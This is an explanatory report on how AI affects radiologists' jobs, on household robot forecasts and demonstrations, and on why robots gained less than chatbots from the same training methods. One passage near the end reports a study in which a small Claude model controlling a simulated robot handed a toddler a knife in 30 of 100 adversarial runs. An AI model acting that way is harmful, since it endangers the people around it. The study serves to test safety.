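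Britain has a similar shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every UK radiology department answered, found that the number of consultants (fully trained specialists) grew by 4.3% in a year, while complex scans, such as CT and MRI, increased by 9% in England. The college estimates that the UK needs another 2,313 full-time radiologists, a shortfall of 32%, but it represents radiologists and uses its own definition of need. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze, so part of the shortage is work that the health service wants done but has not funded.

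### Approved tools and everyday use

The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 25 AI products for radiology by 2016. By February 2026 it had approved 1,041, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a repost of a CNN article. But only about 30% of US radiologists used AI routinely in 2025. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70% of radiologists had a positive view of AI tools, while 46% said the tools were as accurate as they had expected.

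In Britain, 75% of radiology departments use AI, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Among the departments that use it for interpretation, 13% told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and most noticed no change. Among users of tools that draft reports, 24% reported less work, but only 11% of departments had such a tool.

### How much of the job is reading scans

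Radiologists do several kinds of work, and most AI products help with only one of them. A 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Works in Progress, found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and performing procedures. A reader objected that the study also counted meals and personal time, and that not every radiologist teaches or performs procedures. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the figure at 48% for British consultants, who also spend 16% of their time on meetings where specialists plan patients' treatment.

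This limits how much a faster reader can save. If reading takes 48% of the time and AI halves it, the same work takes 76% as long as before, so each doctor can do 32% more. If AI took over reading completely, each doctor could do 92% more. (Both figures assume that the other tasks grow in step with the number of scans.)

Radiologists do other tasks besides reading scans, which makes job losses from AI smaller but does not rule them out. If AI did all the reading and demand stayed the same, hospitals could get the other tasks done with about half as many radiologists. These tasks also give little protection to doctors who read scans from home for remote-reading companies, because those doctors do few of them. About 650 British consultants, a tenth of the total, now work mainly for such companies.

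*Prediction Machines*, a book by Gans and his co-authors, used this kind of reasoning. It listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the software. It added that other specialists might take over these roles from radiologists, which has not happened on any large scale.

### Signatures, insurance and payment

US law and payment rules make it hard to do without a doctor even where the software is good enough. According to Works in Progress, the FDA requires the maker of a tool that assists a doctor to show only that the tool matches a product already on sale. The maker of a tool that works alone must also show that it will reject any scan it can't read reliably, such as a blurred one.

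A hospital that uses software to read scans needs insurance, and many insurers cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one software fault could harm many patients at once, much as a fault in a robotaxi's software can affect a whole fleet. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that detects eye disease without a doctor, avoided this problem by promising to pay for the program's mistakes.

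Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a doctor does the final reading. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with AI would save on salaries but lose these payments.

Payment also affects which tools doctors use alongside their own reading, and it can increase a tool's use even if the tool doesn't improve. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes software that measures fatty deposits in the heart's arteries. In late 2025, hospitals and clinics billed for it with 1.9% of CT scans of those arteries. The share rose to 7.1% by the second quarter of 2026, after private insurers agreed to cover the software and it received a permanent billing code.

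Generous payment can also spread a tool that doesn't help. From 2001, Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with an early kind of detection software. By 2010, they used it on about 74% of US mammograms. Yet a study of 43 clinics found that those using such software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* concludes that the law protects radiologists as much as any skill does. Customers can't legally hire anyone else, and whoever replaced a radiologist would probably face lawsuits. But US payment rules can't be the whole explanation, because Britain's National Health Service pays most of its radiologists a salary instead of a fee for each signature, and it badly needs more capacity. Only 13% of its departments that use AI tools to interpret images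 have noticed the tools saving doctors' time. That share should be higher if the tools could already save large amounts of it.

### When faster reading reduces employment

Suppose 100 radiologists each read 10,000 scans a year, and a new tool lets each read 25% more, or 12,500. The number of radiologists needed is 100 × (1 + v) / (1 + p), where v is the growth in the total number of scans and p is the growth in scans per radiologist, here 0.25.

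| Scans a year | Growth in scans | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | None | 80 |
| 1,100,000 | 10% | 88 |
| 1,250,000 | 25% | 100 |
| 1,400,000 | 40% | 112 |

Employment falls if productivity grows faster than the number of scans, and rises if productivity grows more slowly. In the third row nobody loses a job, but the hospital would have needed 125 radiologists without the tool. AI can therefore do the work of many doctors without replacing any who are already employed.

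The number of complex scans in the UK grew by an average of 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate, extra scans would offset a one-time productivity gain of 25% in just under four years, and the 32% gain from halving reading time in less than five. AI would have to keep raising productivity by more than 5.9% every year to reduce the number of doctors needed over a longer period.

Some people argue that faster reading itself creates the extra scans, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Lower prices alone probably can't explain them. If the doctor's reading makes up a fifth of a scan's cost, a 25% gain in productivity lowers the total cost by only 4%. It would be surprising if a 4% saving, which insured patients may not even notice, led to 25% more scans.

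Shorter waits are a more plausible cause. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, the typical wait for an X-ray report on an emergency patient who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners also got faster and better in those years, so digital images don't explain all of the increase. But the episode shows that radiologists can become much more productive without employment falling.

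Demand for radiologists may not rise this way again, because somebody also has to take the scans. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than a labour market of its size should have. If a shortage of technologists or scanners limits the number of scans, faster reading will clear the backlog and then reduce the need for radiologists.

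### How radiologists use AI's advice

All of these calculations assume that AI makes doctors more productive. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI model's predictions, and with both. The predictions were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of a given abnormality. The researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

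The AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A perfect combination of the model's prediction and the radiologist's own judgement would have reached an AUC of 0.88.

The radiologists did no better on average with the AI's help than without it, and took about 4% longer. They did take the AI's estimates into account, and the gap between those estimates and their own shrank by 18%. The help improved their answers when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely, but made them worse when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

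Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before the X-ray is read, and a radiologist and the AI each raise it to 70% because of the same shadow. The combined estimate should stay at about 70%. It would rise to about 84% only if the two had relied on independent evidence of that strength.

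The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a doctor, and seldom to a doctor with AI advice. This suggests that the best use of AI might be to remove doctors from some cases altogether rather than to advise them.

The experiment has limits. Agarwal and colleagues first issued the paper in 2023, and the AI model dates from 2019. Only about 14% of the radiologists worked in the US, and the main results cover two broad types of abnormality. Radiologists might also get better at using a tool with months of practice. But current users have similar complaints. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which findings are real.

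A later study at 11 Chicago-area hospitals had better results with software that drafted X-ray reports for doctors to correct. Northwestern Engineering's *New AI Transforms Radiology with Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before* (2025) reports that doctors completed reports 15.5% more efficiently on average, with no loss of accuracy, across nearly 24,000 reports. The results probably differed because a draft saves the doctor writing, whereas a probability is one more thing to consider. The Swedish breast-screening trial saved time by dropping the second reading of most mammograms.

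### Did the forecast discourage students?

Some radiologists fear that talk of AI replacing them has worsened their shortage by discouraging students from entering the field. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, expressed this worry to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The timing makes this possible, because a student who avoided radiology in 2016 would otherwise have joined the workforce by about 2022.

The number of training places, however, limits how many radiologists qualify, so having fewer applicants doesn't reduce that number as long as hospitals still fill the places. In 2026 US hospitals offered 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology and filled 97.6% of them, down from 98.4% in 2025, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*. About 30 places were left empty. Applications have fallen since 2023, and fear of AI may be one reason, but so far the profession has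 lost very few trainees as a result.

Far more of the shortage comes from radiologists leaving the workforce. The share leaving each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. In a workforce of about 37,500, that increase means roughly 500 more departures a year.

In Britain, the forecast didn't leave radiology training posts unfilled. The number of applicants for each first-year post rose from about four in 2013 to 11 in 2025, and the health service has filled at least 99% of the posts every year. This shows that the shortage of radiologists comes from too few training posts, not too few applicants. The rise in applicants doesn't prove that radiology became more attractive, because competition for British medical training has risen in general.

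### The case that replacement has only begun

The data on radiologists' jobs up to 2025 mostly reflect the use of tools that look for one disease at a time. Models that cover a whole type of scan are new, and few hospitals have had time to reorganise around them. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist in Michigan, told Issue Number One that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary cars, and that AI in healthcare is closer to that stage than to today's robotaxis. His comparison suggests that AI now adds to his work because it is at an early stage, and that this could change.

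Some hospital managers think AI could reduce the demand for radiologists immediately. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulations allowed it. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a San Diego radiologist who angrily accused him of having no understanding of the field. The evidence on difficult cases and missed findings supports the radiologist, at least if AI were to read every kind of scan. Katz's claim is more plausible for routine work such as the second reading of mammograms.

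New "AI-native" practices organise their work around the software from the start. At Natoe AI (2026), which reads scans remotely for hospitals, AI drafts a report before a radiologist opens the case, and the radiologist reviews and signs it. Radiology Partners, a large US group, has given a similar reporting system to thousands of its doctors, according to Imaging Technology News' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Introduces Mosaic Reporting* (2026). The Northwestern team claims that its follow-on work, as yet unpublished, shows gains of up to 80%.

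Most of these numbers come from companies with products to sell, and some are inconsistent. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of the software company Rad AI, told Hardner (2026) that its first product saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, and that saving an hour a day could raise productivity by "up to 25% or more". Doing nine hours' work in eight is a gain of 12.5%, and a 25% gain would require saving 1.8 hours. Chang also says that even a 25% gain would not make up for the shortage.

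The shortage is so large that AI could do much more of the work before anyone lost a job. By the Royal College of Radiologists' figures, Britain's consultant radiologists, including temporary ones, would each have to do 48% more work to meet the present need. If their productivity rose by 80% across all their work, that would more than meet the need, and the number of posts might fall. A hospital short of money could also use a smaller gain to leave vacancies unfilled, even with patients still waiting.

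Several measures would reveal the change early.

| Measure | Latest position | Sign that replacement is beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and scans | Both rising | Fewer radiologists employed while scans continue to increase |
| US vacancies | 7,469 in May 2026 | A lasting fall without a matching rise in hiring |
| US pay | Up 9% in 2025 | Radiologists' pay falling behind that of other doctors |
| US training places | 31 more in 2026 than in 2025 | Hospitals cutting places they could fill |
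| Medicare payment | Requires a doctor's final reading | Payment for reports that no doctor has checked |

The first row is decisive because the others can change for reasons other than AI. A recession might reduce vacancies, and a cut in Medicare fees might reduce pay. Scans per doctor are also a poor measure on their own. Britain's complex scans per consultant rose by about 4.5% in the latest year, but hospitals were paying outside companies to read many of them. National totals may also lag, because the first losses would probably come in routine X-rays and remote reading, where doctors spend most of their time on the task that AI does best.

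## What was forecast for household robots and what arrived

In late 2026 the only household robots in wide use do a single job, usually vacuuming, even though housework has none of the legal protection that radiologists have. Nobody needs a licence to do housework, and a family that wants a robot doesn't have to persuade an insurer or a hospital manager. If rules were the main obstacle to automation, robots should have taken over housework long before software threatened any doctor.

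### The forecasts and their deadlines

The best-known forecast is *A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007), which appeared in the January 2007 issue of Scientific American, published in December 2006. In it, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s, just before personal computers took off. He gave no date of his own and wrote that nobody could be certain the industry would ever reach critical mass. But he cited South Korea's information ministry, which hoped to put a robot in every home there by 2013, and the Japanese Robot Association, which expected personal robots to be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025.

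Later forecasts came mostly from companies with something to sell.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Relied mainly on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean ministry, cited by Gates | A robot in every home | 2013 | Industrial policy | Not reached |
| Japanese Robot Association, cited by Gates | Sales above $50 billion a year | 2025 | Market growth | Far below |
| Jibo, July 2014 | A talking "family robot" for $499 | End of 2015 | Speech recognition and a new market | Arrived in late 2017 at $899 |
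| Seven Dreamers, October 2015 | Laundroid, a cabinet that folds laundry | 2017 | AI that recognises clothes | Never on sale |
| FoldiMate, 2016 | A folding machine for about $850 | 2018 | Cheap mechanical parts | Never on sale |
| Elon Musk, August 2021 | A prototype of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot | 2022 | AI from Tesla's cars | Shown in September 2022 |
| Musk, April 2022 | Optimus in production | 2023 | The same | Missed |
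| Musk, September 2022 | Orders open in three to five years, for under $20,000 | 2025 to 2027 | AI and mass production | Not yet on sale |
| Musk, April 2024 | Sales outside Tesla | End of 2025 | The same | None |
| Musk, January 2025 | Several thousand doing useful work | End of 2025 | The same | None |

Gates based his case on falling hardware prices and shared software. The price of laser range finders, which robots use to measure distances, had fallen from about $10,000 to $2,000 in a few years. His main worry was that every robot maker had to write its software from scratch, and Microsoft was developing a product to change that. Microsoft gave up on the product in 2014, but by then researchers everywhere were using a free alternative, the Robot Operating System, and sensors and computers had become even cheaper. Robots that do general housework still didn't arrive, so neither software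 standards nor sensor prices can have been the main obstacle. The difficulty of grasping objects that differ in size, texture and fragility, which Gates had also mentioned, is a better candidate.

Musk based his forecast on Tesla's AI. When he introduced Optimus in August 2021, with a dancer in a robot costume, he called Tesla's cars "semi-sentient robots on wheels" and reasoned that software that could navigate a street could also navigate in a human-shaped body. This is close to a general-factor forecast, although it extrapolates from one physical task to another. Its obvious weaknesses were that Tesla's cars couldn't drive themselves at the time and that most housework requires touching objects, which a car mostly has to avoid.

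### Vacuum cleaners, towels and failed companies

The American company iRobot began selling the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, in 2002 for $199. Early models had no map. They drove until they hit something, turned and drove on, and sensors underneath kept them from falling down stairs. That was good enough because vacuuming needs no hands and mistakes do little harm. If the robot misses a patch one day, it will probably clean it the next. Owners also help by picking up socks and cables first.

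The market researcher IDC estimated that about 20.6 million robot vacuum cleaners, worth $9.3 billion, were shipped worldwide in 2024. Their value was less than a fifth of the $50 billion that the Japanese Robot Association had expected for all personal robots in 2025. Despite the market's size, the robot vacuum maker iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after losing customers to cheaper Chinese rivals.

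Folding laundry is much harder, because cloth has no fixed shape. In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a PR2, a two-armed research robot that cost about $400,000, to fold towels. The robot lifted a towel, turned it in front of its cameras until it found two neighbouring corners, pulled the towel straight and folded it on a table. It succeeded with all 50 towels in the test, including sizes and patterns that were new to it, but took about 25 minutes per towel. A load of 20 would have taken more than eight hours, so the robot was useless as a product despite its reliability in the laboratory.

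Seven Dreamers, a Japanese company, tried to turn the same idea into a product. Its Laundroid was a cabinet the size of a large fridge that took 5 to 10 minutes to fold each garment and had a planned price of about $16,000. When a reporter for The Verge put in a black T-shirt at a trade show in 2018, the machine got stuck. Staff said its cameras could recognise the brightly coloured shirts they had brought, but not a black one. Seven Dreamers went bankrupt in April 2019. Another company, FoldiMate, avoided the perception problem by having owners clip each garment onto its machine, which left them with much of the work they wanted to escape. FoldiMate closed in 2021.

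Jibo, which had no arms and was built to talk, take photographs and tell stories, failed for a different reason. By the time it reached customers, two years late, they could buy a talking speaker from Amazon for $50. Jibo's makers sold their assets in 2018. SoftBank made about 27,000 units of Pepper, a waist-high humanoid that also talked but did no chores, before stopping production in 2020, according to 凤凰网's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026). Better speech recognition had made possible both these robots and cheaper products like Amazon's speaker.

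### NEO

The most serious attempt to sell a humanoid robot for housework is NEO, from 1X, a company that started in Norway and now builds its robots in California. NEO is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg, about half as much as its competitors, to do less harm if it falls on someone. 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to The Robot Report, the company said NEO would be able to open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. Owners could book a 1X employee to operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned.

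1X states in *NEO Factory* (2026) that customers reserved 10,000 NEOs in five days. These reservations are better evidence of curiosity than of demand, because each took only a refundable $200 deposit. The deposits came to about $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer paid full price.

In April 2026, 1X promised to ship robots to its first customers that year, and it gave the first ones off the production line to its own staff to test at home. 凤凰网 reported that 1X had delivered none to consumers by 27 August. A month later, 辰聪 (2026) wrote in *机器人进家门？* that deliveries had slipped to the first quarter of 2027.

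Reporters who tried 1X's NEO robot saw a remote-controlled machine. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested it in October 2025 while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, according to her results quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025). DroneXL (2025) adds that it took more than a minute to fetch water and five minutes to load a few dishes. Stern did not see it do anything by itself, although 1X sent her a video of it opening a door. When the hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, tried NEO, it lost its balance and couldn't pick up an object from the floor, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

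The operator in Stern's test could already recognise a fork and knew how to fold a shirt, so poor perception or judgement can't explain why the work was so slow. The causes must have been NEO's hands and balance, or the awkwardness of working through a headset with little sense of touch. Software that controls the robot directly might eventually be faster than a person with a headset, but the test is a reason to doubt that a smarter model alone would make NEO a good housekeeper.

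1X has been open about the operators. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said they would do much of the work at first and the company needed recordings from customers' homes to improve the robot. The owner chooses a task and a time in an app, and a ring on the robot's head lights up while an operator is connected. 1X then uses the recording as training data. According to CNET (2025), Børnich also told Stern that NEO would do most things autonomously in 2026, although the quality might lag at first. No robots are in customers' homes yet, so buyers cannot confirm this.

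Remote work is also expensive. 辰聪 cites a survey of more than 1,000 Americans by the consultancy Altman Solon, in which 54% expected a home robot to save them at most six hours a week and 61% would pay at most $14 for each hour saved. Six hours a week at $14 an hour comes to about $4,400 a year. At that rate, a $20,000 robot would take between four and five years to pay for itself, and the $499 monthly rental, about $6,000 a year, would cost more than the time it saved was worth. If an operator did all six hours of work, 1X would receive about $19 an hour from the rental, which would have to cover both the operator's pay and the cost of the robot.

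Tau Robotics offers a humanoid cleaner in San Francisco for $30 an hour. According to De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, a customer was satisfied with the work, but a person was controlling the robot remotely. Such a service can be useful and may produce valuable recordings, but it still needs a human cleaner, who works from another place.

### Figure, Optimus and the Chinese makers

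The other well-known humanoids have come no closer to doing housework for paying customers.

| Robot | Price | Position in late 2026 | Evidence of unaided chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | In staff homes; customers due in early 2027 | None in reporters' tests |
| Figure 03 | No consumer price | Works at a BMW factory | Company videos |
| Tesla Optimus | Target of $20,000 | Not on sale | None |
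| GigaAI SeeLight S1 | Free during a trial | Trial planned for 100 homes | A breakfast in a model flat |
| Unitree R1 | $5,900 at launch | On sale to anyone | Not designed for chores |

Figure, a Californian start-up, has the best record of ordinary work, but in a factory rather than a home. Its previous model loaded more than 90,000 parts in an 11-month trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina, and Figure 03 started there in June 2026, running for about 16 hours a day, according to 辰聪. Factory parts have the same shape every time and arrive in the same place. Musk admitted in early 2026 that no Optimus robot was yet doing useful work, and he now talks of selling it to the public by the end of 2027.

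Chinese companies make most of the humanoids delivered to customers. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the number a year earlier. HumanoidMegaHub, a robotics news site, gives a similar figure from Counterpoint Research and a total of more than 38,000 for the year so far. It attributes most of the latest growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Chinese official figures are higher, with more than 40,000 in the first half of the year alone, perhaps because they count production instead of deliveries or define a humanoid more loosely.

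These totals are very weak evidence about housework. Alex Zhou, who founded the robotic-hand maker LinkerBot, told Bloomberg that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working, and that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes his estimate and also reports that Agility Robotics, a warehouse robotics company that has sold humanoids for longer than almost anyone, had revenue of only $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

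The best public test of household skills so far went badly. The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in China in August 2026, included a household contest for the first time. According to 辰聪, some robots gouged the casing of a wardrobe and a washing machine, and others pulled off door handles. Robots treat such objects far more delicately in their makers' videos.

### How to read a robot demonstration

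A genuine video can still give a very misleading idea of what a robot can do, mostly because of five details.

The Berkeley team showed its towel folding at 50 times real speed and labelled the video as such. The shirt that NEO took two minutes to fold would take 12 seconds in a video played at ten times real speed. Viewers can judge a video's true speed from the movement of people and pets in the background, running water and falling objects.

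A demonstration is stronger evidence of a robot's reliability when it includes more attempts. If a robot succeeds with probability s each time, it succeeds n times in a row with probability sⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate consistent with the demonstration, at 95% confidence. That rate is 94% for the PR2's 50 successes in a row and 5% for a single success. Even 94% would be poor in a home, since a robot that did 20 small jobs a day would fail at more than one of them on average.

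In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt, and viewers noticed an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in step with the robot's. He added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. That October, people remotely helped Optimus robots serving drinks at a Tesla event. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked videos from ten product launches and demonstrations by robot makers. Only three, all from Figure, had a label stating that the robot acted autonomously, and five had no information on whether it did. A missing label doesn't prove that a person was in control, but a company whose robot works alone has a strong reason to say so.

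Staff can prepare the room by clearing the floor, controlling the lighting and putting each cup where the robot is set up to find it. They can also tidy up between attempts, which is part of the chore in a real home.

A robot trained in one kitchen may depend on details of that kitchen, much as the X-ray networks depended on details of particular hospitals. The most convincing test takes place in a home that wasn't used for training, with the owner's belongings. The PR2 was tested on unfamiliar towels, but in a laboratory.

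### A breakfast in Wuhan

In June 2026 GigaAI, a company in Wuhan, China, showed reporters its household robot, the SeeLight S1. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that when asked to prepare breakfast, the robot rolled to a counter, picked up bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served the meal in under eight minutes. A second robot handled laundry at the same time.

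| Check | What reporters saw | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A live performance, in under eight minutes | Good: editing can't have hidden the time |
| Attempts | One breakfast | Weak: consistent with frequent failures |
| Operator | The robot responded to a spoken command | Weak: someone could still have helped remotely |
| Room | A model flat of about 150 square metres | Weak: larger and probably tidier than most homes |
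| New objects | Bread, chicken and a microwave | Weak: the robot had probably practised with them |

人民網's *中国初の家庭向け汎用ロボット、湖北省武漢市で体験運用開始* (2026) notes that a reporter asked the robot for bread and then for chicken wings from the microwave. This makes the demonstration a little stronger, because the robot can't have been replaying one fixed routine if the reporter chose the request freely. The request would prove much less if the reporter picked it from a short menu that the company suggested.

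The accounts also disagree about whether the robot had reached real homes. Shen and Du wrote on 7 June that the first 100 robots had entered household testing. A day later, *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (闫, 2026) reported that a free trial in 100 homes would begin in the third quarter. A third-quarter start fits better with a demonstration in a model flat. The breakfast is good evidence that the SeeLight S1 can do a sequence of simple kitchen tasks at a tolerable speed in a familiar place, but almost no evidence of how it would perform in a stranger's kitchen.

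### Which forecasts came true

Gates was right that the household robots that succeeded would mostly be specialised machines that looked nothing like people, and the robot vacuum cleaner fits that description. He was also right that hardware would become cheap. Musk's forecast of a humanoid for under $20,000 has come true, but for other companies' robots. The Unitree R1 sells for less than a third of that price and can run and do cartwheels, but it can't yet do household chores such as washing up.

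Forecasts of general household help have missed every deadline so far. South Korea's target is now 13 years overdue. Musk's forecast of Optimus sales outside Tesla is a year overdue, but the window he gave in 2022 for opening orders runs until September 2027, so he could still meet it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2026 that humanoids would match human ability that year, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). The examples of the wardrobe and the door handles make that look very unlikely in the few weeks left.

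Few people remember what may be Gates's most accurate prediction, that computers would soon let people "manipulate objects in places where we are not physically present". The cleaner from Tau Robotics lets people do this.

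## Why robots gained less than chatbots from the same methods

Most of the new household robots run on neural networks closely related to those behind chatbots. A chatbot first learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, then practises on problems whose answers a program can check. From about 2023, roboticists applied the same two steps to movement. Robots have improved a great deal as a result, but recordings of movement are much scarcer than text, and practice is slow when every attempt takes place in a real kitchen.

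### From camera images to movements

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a leading example in *π0.7* (2026), a paper named after the model. They work at Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco. Building such a model takes four steps:

1. Engineers start with a vision-language network, which has already learned from web pages and pictures to answer questions about images. π0.7 uses Google's Gemma 3, which has 4 billion adjustable settings.
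2. People record demonstrations by *teleoperation*, controlling a robot directly while a computer saves the camera images, the positions of the joints and every motor command. They label each recording with an instruction, such as "open the fridge door".
3. Engineers add a smaller network that produces motor commands, and train the model to reproduce what the operators did.
4. The robot attempts tasks by itself, and engineers train the model further on the results so that it favours actions that worked.

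The output is a short sequence of movements. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff* (2026) describes a small model that uses seven numbers for each step: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. It produces 50 steps at a time, or 350 numbers. π0.7 also produces 50 steps, which last one second on most of its robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before the model processes new images and generates a new sequence.

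π0.7 produces a sequence by starting with random numbers and refining them in five rounds into a plausible movement. Predicting the average of all the demonstrations would be simpler but work badly. For example, if half the operators passed a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would hit the cup.

Copying people also leaves a robot poorly prepared for its own mistakes. A small error moves the gripper somewhere no operator ever put it, where the model's next prediction is likely to be worse. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the harm from such errors can grow with the square of a task's length. Even if errors didn't build on each other, long tasks would be hard to finish. A robot that plans twice a second makes 480 plans in a four-minute task. If each plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the task, the robot finishes it only 62% of the time. A chatbot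 can correct a bad line in its working, but some of a robot's mistakes, such as spilling milk, can't be undone.

Practice helps because the robot encounters its own mistakes. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence used trial and error to train π\*0.6, an earlier model, and reported that this more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks. But robots practise much more slowly than chatbots, which can attempt thousands of maths problems at once. A robot that takes four minutes to make coffee can make at most 360 attempts a day, and someone has to clean up between them. Simulated practice is faster, but still slow compared with a chatbot's. A laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University needed 18 hours on eight powerful graphics processors to simulate 1,000 attempts at household tasks, according to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

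### What carries over from text and photographs

Training on text and photographs helps a robot most with recognising objects and understanding instructions. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early vision-language-action model from 2023, learned from web data and robot recordings together. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) notes that this training made RT-2 better at handling unfamiliar objects and instructions. In DeepMind's tests, it succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

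π0.7 can follow an instruction to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup", although operators never labelled a spoon that way. It can also use some appliances that it has hardly seen. When Physical Intelligence asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The engineers then trained a planning model on those instructions, and the robot did about as well with this model as with a person coaching it. They found only two recordings of their own robots with an air fryer, both of a robot closing one. Knowledge of what an air fryer is, and of the order in which to use it, had apparently come partly from the web.

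The robot still had to grip a handle and push a basket, and text rarely describes these movements in enough detail. A recipe may include squeezing a lemon, but it doesn't record the force on each finger every few milliseconds. Captioned photographs have a similar limit. "A mug on a table" is a correct caption wherever the mug's handle points, but a gripper a centimetre off may miss the handle. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) finds that the visual details most useful for movement, such as edges and depth, often peak in the middle layers of a network and fade before the final one.

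Robots also need specific training to recover from mistakes. The Shanghai researchers tested how often a robot making pour-over coffee recovered after failing at either of two steps with the paper filter. When the robot just tried again, it recovered in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a small network that took account of the failed attempt raised those figures to 94 and 82. The original model attempted the right action with the filter but kept repeating movements that didn't work.

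A model that shows good judgement in text can still act dangerously when controlling a robot if it misunderstands its surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when given the situations as text. But when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a home.

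### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots have less training data than chatbots, and Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the difference in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.

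A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 86,000 years to finish them. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, or 8,800 hours. Companies had taken almost a year to collect it, so he calculated that they would need 100,000 years to match the amount of data used to train chatbots.

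That calculation assumed a fixed rate of data collection, an assumption that was soon out of date. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of recordings of real manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, closing the gap would still take about 1,700 years. But 10,000 robots recording for eight hours a day would close it in 30 years, and 100,000 robots would close it in three. If operators cost $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford.

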